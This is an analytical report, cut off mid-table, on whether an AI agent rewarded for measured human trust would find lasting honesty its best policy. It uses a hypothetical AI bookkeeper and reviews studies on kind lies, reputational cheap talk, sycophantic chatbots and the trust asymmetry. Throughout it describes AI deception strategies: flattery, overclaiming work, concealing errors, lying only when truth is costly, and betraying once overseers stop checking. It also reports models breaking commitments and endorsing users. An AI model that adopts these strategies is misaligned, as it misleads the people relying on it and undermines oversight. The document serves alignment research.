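# Would an Agent Rewarded for Human Trust Find Lasting Honesty Its Best Strategy?

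## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that raised the reward more frequent. A chess program is rewarded for winning. A chat assistant's reward often comes from people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate an answer well when they believe it. It would be a small change to reward a system for trust itself. Such a system is a trust-rewarded agent, and its reward rises as people trust it more, as measured by something like a survey, a star rating or a count of the tasks people delegate to it. The agent can raise that measure by deserving trust or by faking the signs of deserving it. The question here is which of these brings more reward in the long run.

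### The trust-maximiser proposal

Jan Kirchner, a computational neuroscientist, and Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who also writes about AI risks, raised the question in February 2022, after working on it at AI Safety Camp, a research programme on the dangers of advanced AI. They worried that an advanced AI would deceive people. It would find power useful whatever its goal, people would try to limit that power, and fooling them would often be the easiest way around the limits, because people are fairly easy to fool. Kirchner and von Wendt asked what would change if the AI's goal were to maximise the total trust that human adults can be expected to place in it, added up over time. They called an AI with this goal a trust-maximiser.

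They concede at once that it might lie its way to trust. Their case that it might do better by honesty goes like this:

1. Trust takes a long time to grow and very little time to fall. One discovered lie can undo years of work.
2. Lies tend to surface. False promises fall due and nobody can keep them, and even a superintelligent liar could not be sure that people would never see through it.
3. Trust that rests on lies therefore gets shakier as time passes.
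4. An agent can keep up honesty indefinitely, and a long honest record makes its next statement easier to believe.
5. Over a long enough period, then, honesty may collect more trust in total, even if lies would have earned more in the first weeks.

The logic is fine, but steps 1 and 2 are factual claims, and Kirchner and von Wendt offer little evidence for either. Step 1, the trust asymmetry, says that bad evidence lowers trust more than equally strong good evidence raises it. They support it by comparing trust to a tree, which takes decades to grow but can come down in minutes. An early critic pointed out that people who catch their favourite political leader lying mostly carry on as before. Von Wendt answered that such followers trust the leader to serve their interests and never much trusted the leader's words. That is probably right, but it also weakens step 1, because an agent whose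 reward includes people's feeling that it is "on my side" might lose very little when they discover a lie.

Whether honesty gives the higher total depends on several quantities, most of which Kirchner and von Wendt list. People give a newcomer with no record some initial trust. Trust then grows at some speed, quite possibly faster for a liar, towards a ceiling. The honest ceiling could be lower than the level a liar reaches for a while, because an honest adviser has to admit what it doesn't know. The liar's total also depends on the exposure probability, which is the chance in each period that people find a lie to be false and recognise it as a lie, and on how far trust falls afterwards. The liar may later win back some trust, up to a recovery level. Honest agents can lose trust too, if a rival accuses them falsely. The last quantity is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to the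 next period relative to the present one.

The agent can change some of these quantities itself. An honest agent gains from better education and better policing of fraud, because both make its competitors' lies easier to catch, while a dishonest one gains from becoming a better liar. Intelligence and knowledge make deception easier but aren't needed for honesty, so the probability of exposure may well fall as the agent improves. Kirchner and von Wendt admit that a very powerful system might fool people as thoroughly as a master's tricks fool a dog, and that nobody would ever find out. Step 2 would then be false and the argument would fail. They add that such a system would probably have had to be honest while it was gaining power, and that it is unclear what would make it switch. But if the agent was honest because honesty earned it more reward, it seems to have a clear motive to switch once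 lying earns more. Von Wendt granted roughly this in later discussion.

Kirchner and von Wendt mention the option of writing honesty into the goal, as in "maximise trust while always being honest". This needs a workable definition of "honest", and it gives up the interesting part of their claim, that honesty might turn out to be the best strategy without anyone demanding it.

### Trust as a means and trust as the goal

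People often lie to gain trust, which seems odd if honesty is a good way to gain it. Kirchner and von Wendt explain this by what people want the trust for. A politician may need it only until election day, and a swindler only until the money arrives. Exposure after that does them little harm, because they have already used the trust to get what they wanted.

Machines can end up in the swindler's position, where trust is only a means to something else. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that agents whose strategies evolved only to win a competition drifted towards heavy deception without being guided towards it. Some agents guided towards honesty still won consistently, but they needed much more intense rhetoric, and their honest tactics carried over to new scenarios less well than deceptive ones did. Because trust mattered in these experiments only as far as it helped agents win, the results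 show a risk of rewarding agents for winning, but are weaker evidence about an agent that can't exchange the trust it earns for anything else.

A trust-rewarded agent would be in that second position, at least if trust is its only reward. Exposure at any time would destroy the trust it wants, so it lacks the swindler's motive, but other motives for lying remain. An AI bookkeeper for small firms, rewarded according to its clients' average weekly rating, might praise a hopeless business plan, claim to have checked all 400 invoices after checking 40, or quietly correct last month's error so that nobody learns of it. These lies (flattery, overclaiming and hiding errors) win or protect trust instead of giving it up for some other gain, so making trust the final goal does nothing to discourage them and may even encourage them.

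*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a conversational system can easily display confidence, warmth and apparent empathy whether or not it has shown any competence, and that users may rely on errors it states confidently. The paper says design should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. This report therefore distinguishes measured trust, the number that enters the reward (here the weekly rating), from warranted trust, which matches how reliable and honest the agent is. The agent is rewarded for measured trust and might raise it without persuading anyone of anything, for instance by pressuring the people who fill in the survey.

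### Lies, misleading truths, concealment and honest mistakes

The most common definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The bookkeeper's claim about the 400 invoices is such a statement. Philosophers disagree over whether the statement must also be false in fact. The difference matters in practice for a trust-rewarded agent because a later check will not catch an invented figure that happens to be correct.

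A misleading truth is a true statement from which the listener infers something false. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay gave a well-known example in 1981. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her reply is true, but she went on a date with him last night. The bookkeeper also tells a misleading truth if it filed its first tax return yesterday and says that no client has ever complained about its returns.

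Concealment is deliberate silence that leads someone to a false conclusion. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts it as deception but not as lying. The bookkeeper conceals an error when it corrects the March accounts without telling the client, who goes on believing the original figures were right. Plenty of silence is harmless. For example, a therapist who keeps personal opinions out of a session deceives nobody.

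An honest mistake is a false statement that the speaker believes, as when the bookkeeper misreads a tax threshold and reports the wrong sum. Whether the bookkeeper lied or made a mistake, the client sees a wrong number and has to guess the cause. The client perceives an integrity violation if they attribute the number to dishonesty, and a competence violation if they attribute it to a failure of skill or knowledge.

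Lasting honesty means never trying to create a false belief, even when a lie would raise trust today. It rules out misleading truths and concealment as well as lies. It allows mistakes, and silence that misleads no one.

Some cases are on the border between honesty and dishonesty. If an agent may say only what it believes, it has a reason to believe whatever it benefits from saying. Owain Evans and colleagues raised this worry in 2021, and Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) illustrate something close to it in *Honesty and Its Limits* with Suze, who wants her friend to be happy so much that she notices only what is good in his music. She sincerely tells him it is great, and he takes it to a producer. They think she falls short of full honesty because she knows she is prone to this and knows how much is at stake for him. An agent rewarded for trust could easily come to resemble Suze without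 ever making a statement that anyone could call a lie.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues propose that an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together. Objective reasons are those that a well-informed and kindly bystander would consider when advising the person, whatever the person thinks. An honest act therefore need not raise trust, since a carefully checked truth may sound so unlikely that the listener takes it for a lie. Mary's answer, by contrast, is dishonest even though it may leave John trusting her more.

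So honesty may not earn the reward, even for an agent that makes no mistakes. Honesty gives people reasons to trust the agent, but the reward depends on whether they notice and respond to those reasons. The five-step argument works only to the extent that they do so over time.

### Four policies over time

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "report every error to the client on the day you find it". The agent receives a reward each period, like the bookkeeper's weekly rating, and compares policies by the reward they produce over the whole run.

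Discounting shrinks the later rewards in that comparison. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, a rating point a year from now is worth about 0.004 of a point today. With 0.99, it is worth about 0.59. A bookkeeper with a factor of 0.9 therefore has almost no reason to care whether this week's lie comes out next year, while one with a factor of 0.99 has a strong reason. Kirchner and von Wendt also saw a danger in not discounting at all. An agent that weighs the far future fully might imprison everyone alive to prevent self-destructive wars, expecting later and more numerous generations to trust it for that, and it could do so without lying. They therefore suggest discounting future trust somewhat, but do not settle on a figure.

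In a repeated game, the same parties meet again and can respond to what happened before, as when a client decides each month whether to renew the bookkeeper's contract. Betrayal can be rational in a single meeting. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* gives the standard exception, which is that the betrayed party can retaliate if the two expect to meet again. If both know which meeting is the last, the threat of retaliation gives them no reason to avoid betrayal in that meeting.

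Repetition does not guarantee honesty, however. *When Agents Lie* (2026) followed language models through ten rounds of six different games and recorded how often they broke their commitments. In the diner's dilemma, where friends split a bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive dish, a Claude model quickly learned to keep its word, and its trust score rose from 1.00 to 2.92. A GPT model in the same game broke 90 to 100 per cent of its commitments in every round, and trust hardly changed. In the volunteer's dilemma, where someone has to make a sacrifice for the group, the GPT model became less honest with practice, breaking 10 per cent of its commitments at the start and more than 30 per cent within a few rounds.

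For a trust-rewarded agent, four policies are worth telling apart:

- Always honest. The bookkeeper reports every error, including those that will cost it a client.
- Honest except when truth is costly. It reports small errors promptly and hides the rare one that would ruin its rating.
- Honest until a late betrayal. It keeps a spotless record for years and starts to deceive once the clients have stopped checking.
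- Deceptive throughout. It invents whatever figures please the client from the first week.

Kirchner and von Wendt mostly compare permanent honesty with sustained deception, and add that an agent could switch from honesty to deception more easily than back. They give little attention to the policy of being honest except when the truth would hurt the agent, which looks like a more serious rival to permanent honesty than sustained deception is. An agent that lies only occasionally earns nearly as much trust as an honest one. It tells few lies for people to catch, and it tells them when the truth would have hurt it most.

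Late betrayal needs more explanation, since an agent that wants only trust has nothing to steal. It would turn to deception because exposure had become less likely or because the end of the game was near. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues illustrate this policy with a character, Malevolent Melanie, who helps her victim and tells him the truth so that she can steal his money later. Each of her acts, taken alone, gives him some reason to trust her, and his trust does grow. But as parts of her plan, the acts are dishonest from the first day. Her victim cannot see the plan, and until the theft her record is the same as that of someone who will never steal.

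## Decide which kind of trust is rewarded and whether truth earns it

Malevolent Melanie's victim trusted her because she helped him and because what she told him was true. A reward for trust might count only one of these. If it counts only help, an agent can lie without losing reward as long as it stays helpful, so whether honesty is the agent's best strategy depends first on what the reward counts.

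### What the common measures pick up

Researchers mostly agree on three qualities that make people trust someone, which Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman set out in 1995. Ability is skill in the relevant field. Benevolence is a wish to help the person deciding whether to trust. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person accepts, above all honesty. People can judge these qualities separately. A client may think the AI bookkeeper knows tax law and wants the firm to do well, but still suspect it of making the figures look better than they are.

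A designer who wants to reward trust can choose among at least four measures:

- Stated trust. People fill in a survey and mark how far they agree with statements such as "I can trust this person's word". Separate questions can cover separate qualities. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, for example, gives one score for belief in a system's capability (performance trust) and another for belief in its integrity (moral trust).
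- Ratings. People give stars or a thumbs-up, usually to a single answer and soon after reading it. A rating mixes all the qualities together, along with how pleasant the answer was to read.
- Money passed in a trust game. One player gets a small sum and can keep it or pass it to a second player. Passed money grows, often threefold, and the second player then shares it or keeps it all. People pass money when they expect the other player not to exploit them, which is mostly a judgement of benevolence.
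- Reliance. People act on what the agent tells them without checking it. This depends more on whether they think the agent is truthful and right. The number of tasks people delegate is a related measure, though people also delegate for reasons unrelated to trust.

These measures are often correlated. In every trust game experiment in *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015), the correlation between people's stated trust and whether they passed money was at least 0.70. But in one case from the same experiments, two measures led to opposite conclusions about honesty.

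### Kind lies raise one kind of trust and lower another

Levine and Schweitzer suspected that earlier research had confused lying with selfishness, because nearly all the lies it covered were selfish. They separated the two with a coin-flip game. A sender sees the coin land on heads and tells a receiver either "heads" or "tails". The receiver, who knows nothing else, then guesses how it landed. In one version, a correct guess pays the sender $2 and the receiver nothing, while a wrong guess pays the sender $1.75 and the receiver $1. The sender can therefore lie to help the receiver, at a cost of 25 cents.

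Participants took the receiver's part and then learned how the coin had landed, what the sender knew and what each outcome paid, so they knew whether the sender had lied. They then played a trust game with the same sender. Of the 121 participants, 56 per cent of those with a lying sender passed their money, against 32 per cent of those with an honest one. In a second experiment, 257 people watched a sender lie to someone else or tell the truth, and they still trusted the liar more often, by 39 per cent to 21, so gratitude for the extra dollar can't explain the result. A third experiment used lies that cost the sender nothing or even brought the sender a little extra, and the gap was wider still, at 63 per cent to 37.

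These results look terrible for the trust asymmetry, since people discovered a lie and trusted the liar more. However, the honest senders in these comparisons had told a truth that left their partner with nothing. Levine and Schweitzer therefore reversed the payoffs for half of the 312 people in their next experiment, so that the truth was now kind and the lie selfish. The percentages who passed money were:

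| Sender's choice | Told the truth | Lied |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | 47% | 48% |
| Selfish | 26% | 24% |

Lying made no difference to how many people passed the money, but kindness nearly doubled that number. An online repeat with 974 people included a group who did not learn what the sender had chosen. In that group, 47 per cent passed money, compared with 69 per cent after a kind choice and 25 per cent after a selfish one.

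So an agent rewarded for trust gains nothing from a kind lie when a kind truth is available. It is tempted to lie when the truth hurts, as when a client asks the bookkeeper about a hopeless business plan. Even then, the experiments probably overstate how much trust the lie would earn. Their monetary payoffs made the sender's kindness obvious, whereas a client who finds out that the bookkeeper praised a bad plan has to guess why. The stakes were also tiny, and nobody had to go on working with the liar.

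Among the 312 people, honest senders scored 3.46 on a seven-point scale of stated trust and liars 3.05, although both received money about equally often. An agent rewarded for its survey score would therefore have had a small reason to be honest, but one rewarded for receiving money in the game would not.

The difference between measures was much bigger in the last experiment. Levine and Schweitzer showed 457 people a sender's record over four rounds with four different partners. The sender had either lied every time to the partner's benefit or told the truth every time, including in rounds where the truth left both of them worse off. Some participants then played the trust game with this sender. The others played a new game called Rely-or-Verify, in which the sender claims that the amount of money in a jar is odd or even. Participants who rely on the claim earn $1.50 if it is true and nothing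 if it is false. Checking pays $1 either way, so relying pays more on average only if the claim is more than two-thirds likely to be true. The sender earns most by making a false claim that the participant doesn't check.

| What participants did | After an honest record | After a record of kind lies |
|---|---|---|
| Passed money in the trust game | 40% | 57% |
| Relied on the claim | 57% | 37% |

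In a pilot group that knew nothing about the sender, 31 per cent relied on the claim. So an honest record raised reliance a great deal, while a record of kind lies left it about the same.

The same four lies would raise or lower an agent's reward depending on which kind of trust is rewarded. A designer who asks users whether the assistant has their interests at heart is probably measuring something close to what the trust game measures, and would be rewarding kind lies. Rewarding unchecked reliance seems to favor honesty much more, but here too the participants knew for certain who had lied. Real clients have to go by what they believe, and an undetected liar can look even better to them than an honest agent.

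### Why a truth can cost trust when nobody lies

Suppose a client is 80 per cent sure of claim X, that the firm made a profit last quarter. The bookkeeper has gone through the accounts and knows that X is false. The client thinks the bookkeeper is equally likely to be a good source, which is right 90 per cent of the time, or a poor one, which is right 50 per cent of the time.

A good source would say "profit" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, because it is usually right and the client thinks a profit likely. A poor source would say it half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the client's new belief that the bookkeeper is good:

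- after "profit": 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60
- after "loss": 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 0.34

The bookkeeper lost about a third of its standing by telling the truth, and the client's reaction was reasonable. Someone who is probably right should expect good sources to agree with them more often than poor ones do, so disagreement is some evidence that a source is poor.

The facts may come out later, for instance when the bank statement arrives. Then the client can compare the report with what happened. A report that proves right lifts the belief to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50) ≈ 0.64, and one that proves wrong drops it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) ≈ 0.17. If f is the chance that the facts come out, the average belief that the bookkeeper is good will be:

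- if it tells the truth: 0.64f + 0.34(1 − f)
- if it says "profit": 0.17f + 0.60(1 − f)

Without rounding, telling the truth earns more only if the facts come out more than about 35 per cent of the time (f ≈ 0.35), and how often they do varies a lot between tasks. The threshold depends on how sure the client was. It falls to about 14 per cent at 60 per cent confidence and rises to about 46 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In this example it never exceeds 50 per cent, so if the client learns the facts more often than not, the bookkeeper earns more by telling even a very stubborn client the truth.

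The calculation assumes that the client treats every report as an honest attempt and never wonders whether the bookkeeper said "profit" to please. A suspicious client would learn less from agreement. The calculation also assumes that the client takes a wrong report as a sign only of poor skill. If the client recognised it as a lie and gave up on the bookkeeper completely, the belief would drop to zero instead of 0.17 and the threshold would fall to about 28 per cent.

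Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used this logic in 2006 to explain media bias. In their model, newspapers want a reputation for accuracy, and readers judge accuracy partly by whether a report fits what they already believe. The newspapers therefore slant the news towards their readers' beliefs, even if no owner has a political motive. The model predicts less slant where readers get independent evidence of what happened.

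### Advisers who are unsure or who look biased

The bookkeeper in the example knew the answer, but an adviser with only a hint of it may do worse by passing that hint on, even if the facts always come out. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses an expert who receives a private signal about the world and sends a report. ("Cheap talk" is the economists' term for messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender.) An evaluator later sees the truth and judges how good the expert's information was, and the expert cares only about that judgement.

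Their simplest case has two possible answers and an expert that doesn't know its own ability. Let E be the expert's average ability, on a scale where 0 means no better than a coin toss and 1 means always right. Honest reporting can last only if the evaluator's prior belief in X lies between (1 − E)/2 and (1 + E)/2. The good source above has an ability of 0.8 and the poor one 0, so E is 0.4 and the limits are 30 and 70 per cent. Honest reporting therefore can't last if the client is already 80 per cent sure of a profit.

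Suppose the bookkeeper shares the client's 80 per cent belief in a profit, and a quick look at the accounts points to a loss. It doesn't know whether such quick looks are right 90 per cent of the time or 50, so it treats this one as 70 per cent accurate. By Bayes' rule, a profit is still 63 per cent likely. The bookkeeper is therefore more likely to be right if it says "profit", as though the accounts had shown one, and it can do so without stating anything it disbelieves. But it hides the fact that the accounts pointed to a loss, which is the information the client was paying for. This is concealment, or an outright lie if the client asked what the accounts showed.

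Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that when signals can take a continuous range of values, experts can fully reveal what they know only in rare, finely balanced cases. In their main examples, experts shift their reports towards what everyone expected, because an extreme report suggests bad information. Experts who know how able they are do this less, and may even exaggerate if the evaluator expects to hear their overall conclusion instead of the raw signal.

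Reputation also makes it hard to convey how strong the evidence is. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), an earlier version of the theory, shows that an expert can credibly convey the direction of its information but not the intensity. Even the most informative equilibrium has at most two messages. The bookkeeper could credibly report "profit" or "loss", but not "probably a small loss". Clients would also be slow to learn how good the bookkeeper is, because coarse reports give them little to judge by.

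Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory by having people play the game in a laboratory. Misreporting was pervasive, even where honest reporting could last in theory. Reporters told the truth more often when the answer was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. But according to the 2023 version of the paper, the human evaluators had trouble working out what the reporters were doing. They reacted more strongly to accurate messages in the conditions where reporters were more likely to misreport. They were giving reporters credit for guessing the obvious, which would push a trust-rewarded agent further towards saying what everyone expects. When computers did the evaluating, reporters learned to respond to them and became truthful where the answer was very uncertain and the evaluator credulous.

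A listener's own knowledge doesn't always work against honesty, though. In *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, Vong (2025) considered a listener who can act either on prior information or on the word of a sender who wants to look informed. When the prior information is of middling quality, the listener ignores the sender, no matter how well informed the sender is. But very good prior information can make high-quality communication easier. An agent rewarded for reliance might therefore get nothing from fairly knowledgeable people, because they know that it wants to impress them.

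So far the listener has doubted the adviser's accuracy. Stephen Morris's "Political Correctness" (2001) analyses doubts about the adviser's motives. His adviser wants the same things as the decision-maker but knows that some other advisers are biased. In his best-known example, a social scientist who isn't racist concludes that an affirmative action programme would do harm. A racist would also advise against the programme, so honest advice would make her look racist, and people might ignore her later advice. If she cares enough about her later influence, she recommends the programme. Decision-makers can foresee this, so her recommendation tells them little.

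The bookkeeper would have the same problem if clients suspected it of pushing its maker's premium tax service. When a client does need that service, an honest recommendation sounds like a sales pitch and reduces the client's trust in the bookkeeper's benevolence. Morris's adviser at least weighs the harm of bad advice today against the good she can do later, but an agent that wants only trust has no such reason to avoid giving bad advice.

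### People trust chatbots that take their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on how people respond to agreement from an AI. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement or flattery. The researchers first found that 11 language models, of about the GPT-4o generation, endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts tested in which readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

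They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, though they were not told the verdict. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an AI that either took their side or disapproved.

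Cheng and colleagues asked about trust in one of the imagined dilemmas and in the live chats. People who met the sycophantic AI reported:

- 6 to 8 per cent higher performance trust
- 6 to 9 per cent higher moral trust
- 9 to 15 per cent higher ratings of the answers' quality
- 13 per cent more willingness to come back

The second imagined dilemma gave results in the same direction. Participants often called the sycophantic AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". After the live chats, those whose AI had sided with them were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Half of them apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, compared with three-quarters of those whose AI had disapproved.

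The rise in moral trust stands out because that score is supposed to reflect integrity. In Rely-or-Verify, honesty was rewarded because people knew who had lied. Here they didn't know, and they gave higher marks for integrity to the AI that told them what they wanted to hear. A designer can't reward honesty just by asking people about integrity instead of kindness. People also need some way to tell whether the agent has been honest.

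The increases were modest and were measured right after a single conversation, before anyone could have found out that the advice was bad. In the live chats, nobody established who was in the wrong, so those chats measured the gain from agreeing with people. An honest agent makes the same gain whenever the user is right, so dishonesty adds to it only when the user is wrong. There was also no neutral condition for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. A careful flatterer could perhaps exploit this by saying nothing false and letting users infer approval.

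Agreement may have raised trust because participants, like the client in the example, took it as a sign of a good source. Or they may simply have enjoyed hearing that they had behaved well, which is closer to the explanation Cheng and colleagues favour. The difference matters because a client who reasons will think less of the bookkeeper when the bank statement arrives, while someone who comes back for the pleasant feeling may not care much. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, and both probably apply. In either case, companies that train models on users' approval are rewarding agreement.

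One of the imagined-dilemma experiments also found that stated trust and influence can differ. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Participants who thought a person had written the reply reported about one point more moral trust on a seven-point scale. Yet the replies changed both groups' views of their own behaviour about equally. A reward based on surveyed trust would therefore have been lower for the openly artificial adviser, even though it had about the same effect.

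### Admissions that cost trust

An honest agent also has to volunteer unwelcome facts about itself. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on one such disclosure, in which people told others that they had used AI in their work. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust dropped by 16 per cent when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it. In the grading experiment, a teacher who disclosed AI use was also trusted less than one who said nothing (Glessmer, 2025). Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty remained when they varied the wording and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

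Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use. Silence therefore beats disclosure if it lasts, and loses to it if it fails. The break-even point is easy to find. An agent that stays silent pays the cost of exposure only if exposure happens, so silence earns more on average whenever

chance of exposure < cost of disclosing / cost of exposure.

If exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure did, staying silent would lose less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below one half. If exposure reduced trust five times as much, that chance would have to be below one fifth. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann call this a difficult choice for people who use AI and say the penalty for disclosure may or may not fade as AI becomes more common.

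The penalty may not carry over to AI agents, because the experiments tested trust in people. Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traced the loss to a feeling that the work was less typical of how people do the job, and that the person was less committed and less authentic. All of this depends on an expectation that a human should have done the work. Clients who know that their bookkeeper is an AI don't have that expectation. But if they believed that a human accountant reviewed every return, the bookkeeper would disappoint a similar expectation by telling them that nobody does.

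Studies of news come closer to the case of an AI speaking for itself. The Darden School of Business's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people, in which the label "AI-generated" lowered trust in a story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. The honest label therefore took away trust that true stories deserved. But how an agent discloses AI use seems to matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied how much detail readers got about AI's part in writing the news, and found that not every disclosure lowers trust.

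An honest adviser must often admit that it isn't sure, and the evidence on whether this earns trust is mixed. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often, but they got more of the questions right. Zhengtao Xu, Tianqi Song and Yi-Chieh Lee found in 2025 that people trusted a language model more when it expressed a medium amount of uncertainty than when it expressed a lot or very little. A trust-rewarded agent might therefore learn to hedge a little, since that doesn't seem to reduce trust and may sound thoughtful. It would have much less reason to admit that it has no idea, even when admitting it would help people make better decisions.

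## Estimate what a discovered lie costs compared with a failure

A bookkeeper that never admits ignorance must sometimes bluff, and clients will catch some of the bluffs, along with some honest mistakes. The five-step argument holds only if an exposed bluff reduces trust much more than a mistake does. If clients reacted to both the same way, an occasional lie would do the agent no more harm than a slightly higher error rate.

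### Bad news moves trust more than good news

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) is the usual source for the claim that trust falls faster than it grows. Psychologist Paul Slovic gave 103 college students 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their homes. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated the size of the effect from 1 to 7. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. For instance, a safety problem that officials had covered up lowered trust a lot, while a year without reported problems raised it only a little. The one good item with a large effect was a local board with the legal power to shut the plant down, which helps mainly by making trust less necessary.

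Slovic's items weren't matched in strength, though. A cover-up is rare and shocking, while people expect a nuclear plant to go a year without problems. So he showed that the bad news people might hear about a plant outweighs the good news, which is a weaker claim than the trust asymmetry, because the asymmetry compares equally strong evidence. He also mixed dishonesty with accidents and poor management, so his results don't isolate the effect of a lie on trust.

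Later surveys found the same pattern, but it depended on what people already thought. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad events again affected trust more than good ones, but people with settled views tended to interpret events to fit them. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which both people's initial trust in the industry and whether the news was good or bad mattered. Clients who already like the bookkeeper may therefore find an innocent explanation for a suspicious figure, while those who dislike it may give it no credit for a clean year.

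### Why one lie can outweigh many honest months

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) summarise Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer's 1979 explanation of why people judge honesty and skill differently. People assume that a skilled person can perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, but that an unskilled person can't perform well at all. One success is therefore good evidence of skill, and one failure is weak evidence against it. People also assume that an honest person won't cheat in any situation, but that a dishonest person will behave honestly whenever it pays or someone is watching. One dishonest act is therefore strong evidence of dishonesty, and one honest act shows very little.

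Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a client is 80 per cent sure that the bookkeeper is honest, and also 80 per cent sure that it is skilled. An honest bookkeeper tells a serious lie in 1 per cent of months and a dishonest one in 20 per cent. A skilled bookkeeper makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of months and an unskilled one in 30 per cent. To keep things simple, suppose every lie comes to light and the client recognises it. Bayes' rule then gives the client's new beliefs:

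- after a lie: (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20) ≈ 17 per cent sure of honesty
- after a month without a lie: about 83 per cent sure of honesty
- after a serious mistake: (0.8 × 0.10) / (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 57 per cent sure of skill
- after a month without one: about 84 per cent sure of skill

One lie takes away 63 points, and one honest month adds 3. The bookkeeper needs about 14 honest months to get back to where it was before the lie, but only four or five good months to make up for the mistake. A lie is much stronger evidence than an honest month because honest bookkeepers hardly ever lie. The client in this example has no bias against bad news, so Step 1 of the argument could be right in practice even if people weigh equally strong evidence equally.

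How far trust recovers depends mostly on what the client thinks a dishonest bookkeeper will do after being caught. I assumed above that it would lie again in 20 per cent of months.

If the client instead expects a caught liar to behave perfectly for as long as anyone is checking, months of honest behaviour are no evidence that the agent is honest, and the client's belief in its honesty stays near 17 per cent. To regain trust, the agent has to be honest when the client can see that it had both a reason and a chance to lie.

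This explanation works best for serious acts. Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017), in *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, asked Italian and American participants about milder acts. Participants thought a fair person was more likely to sometimes behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. The paper also describes an experiment by Bogdan Wojciszke and others in which very bad acts, such as causing an accident and driving off, weighed more than very good ones. With milder acts, such as pushing to the front of a queue, the difference disappeared.

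An agent that slightly exaggerates its successes, or praises a dull logo, might therefore lose very little trust when people notice. An agent that lies only to hide errors that would ruin its rating can expect less leniency, because people are least likely to dismiss those lies as ordinary lapses.

### One wrong tax return with two explanations

Kim and colleagues compared dishonesty and incompetence directly. Participants played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of a job interview. The recruiter mentioned an accusation from the candidate's last job, that she had filed a return understating a client's capital gains. Some participants heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and others that she had done it on purpose. The wrong return was the same in both versions, and the recruiter had no proof of either accusation.

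In a pilot study, 71 students rated the candidate just before the accusation and just after it, before she could reply. Their average ratings, mostly on seven-point scales, fell by these amounts:

| Rating | Accused of ignorance | Accused of dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.96 | 1.89 |
| Integrity | 1.81 | 2.97 |
| Willingness to hire her | 2.02 | 2.84 |
| Responsibility they would give her | 1.52 | 1.81 |
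| Willingness to take a risk on her | 1.48 | 1.48 |

The last row is a problem for the five-step argument. It measures answers to questions such as whether the manager would give the candidate a critical task without being able to monitor her, which is close to what many people mean by trust, and the scores fell equally in both groups. Dishonesty did hurt her more in the hiring decision, by about 40 per cent. Ignorance of tax law is unusually damaging for a tax accountant, so the gap might be wider in a job that needs less expertise. But an AI bookkeeper is in much the same position as the candidate, and a reward based on people's willingness to rely on it unsupervised might punish its lies and its mistakes about equally.

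The main experiments tested what she should say next. In the first, 200 students saw her either apologise and promise that it wouldn't happen again, or deny everything and blame office politics. In the second, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accountancy board that found her guilty or innocent. These are the average ratings when the accusation stayed unproven and when the board found her guilty:

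| Accusation | Integrity if she apologised | Integrity if she denied it | Hiring if she apologised | Hiring if she denied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, unproven | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
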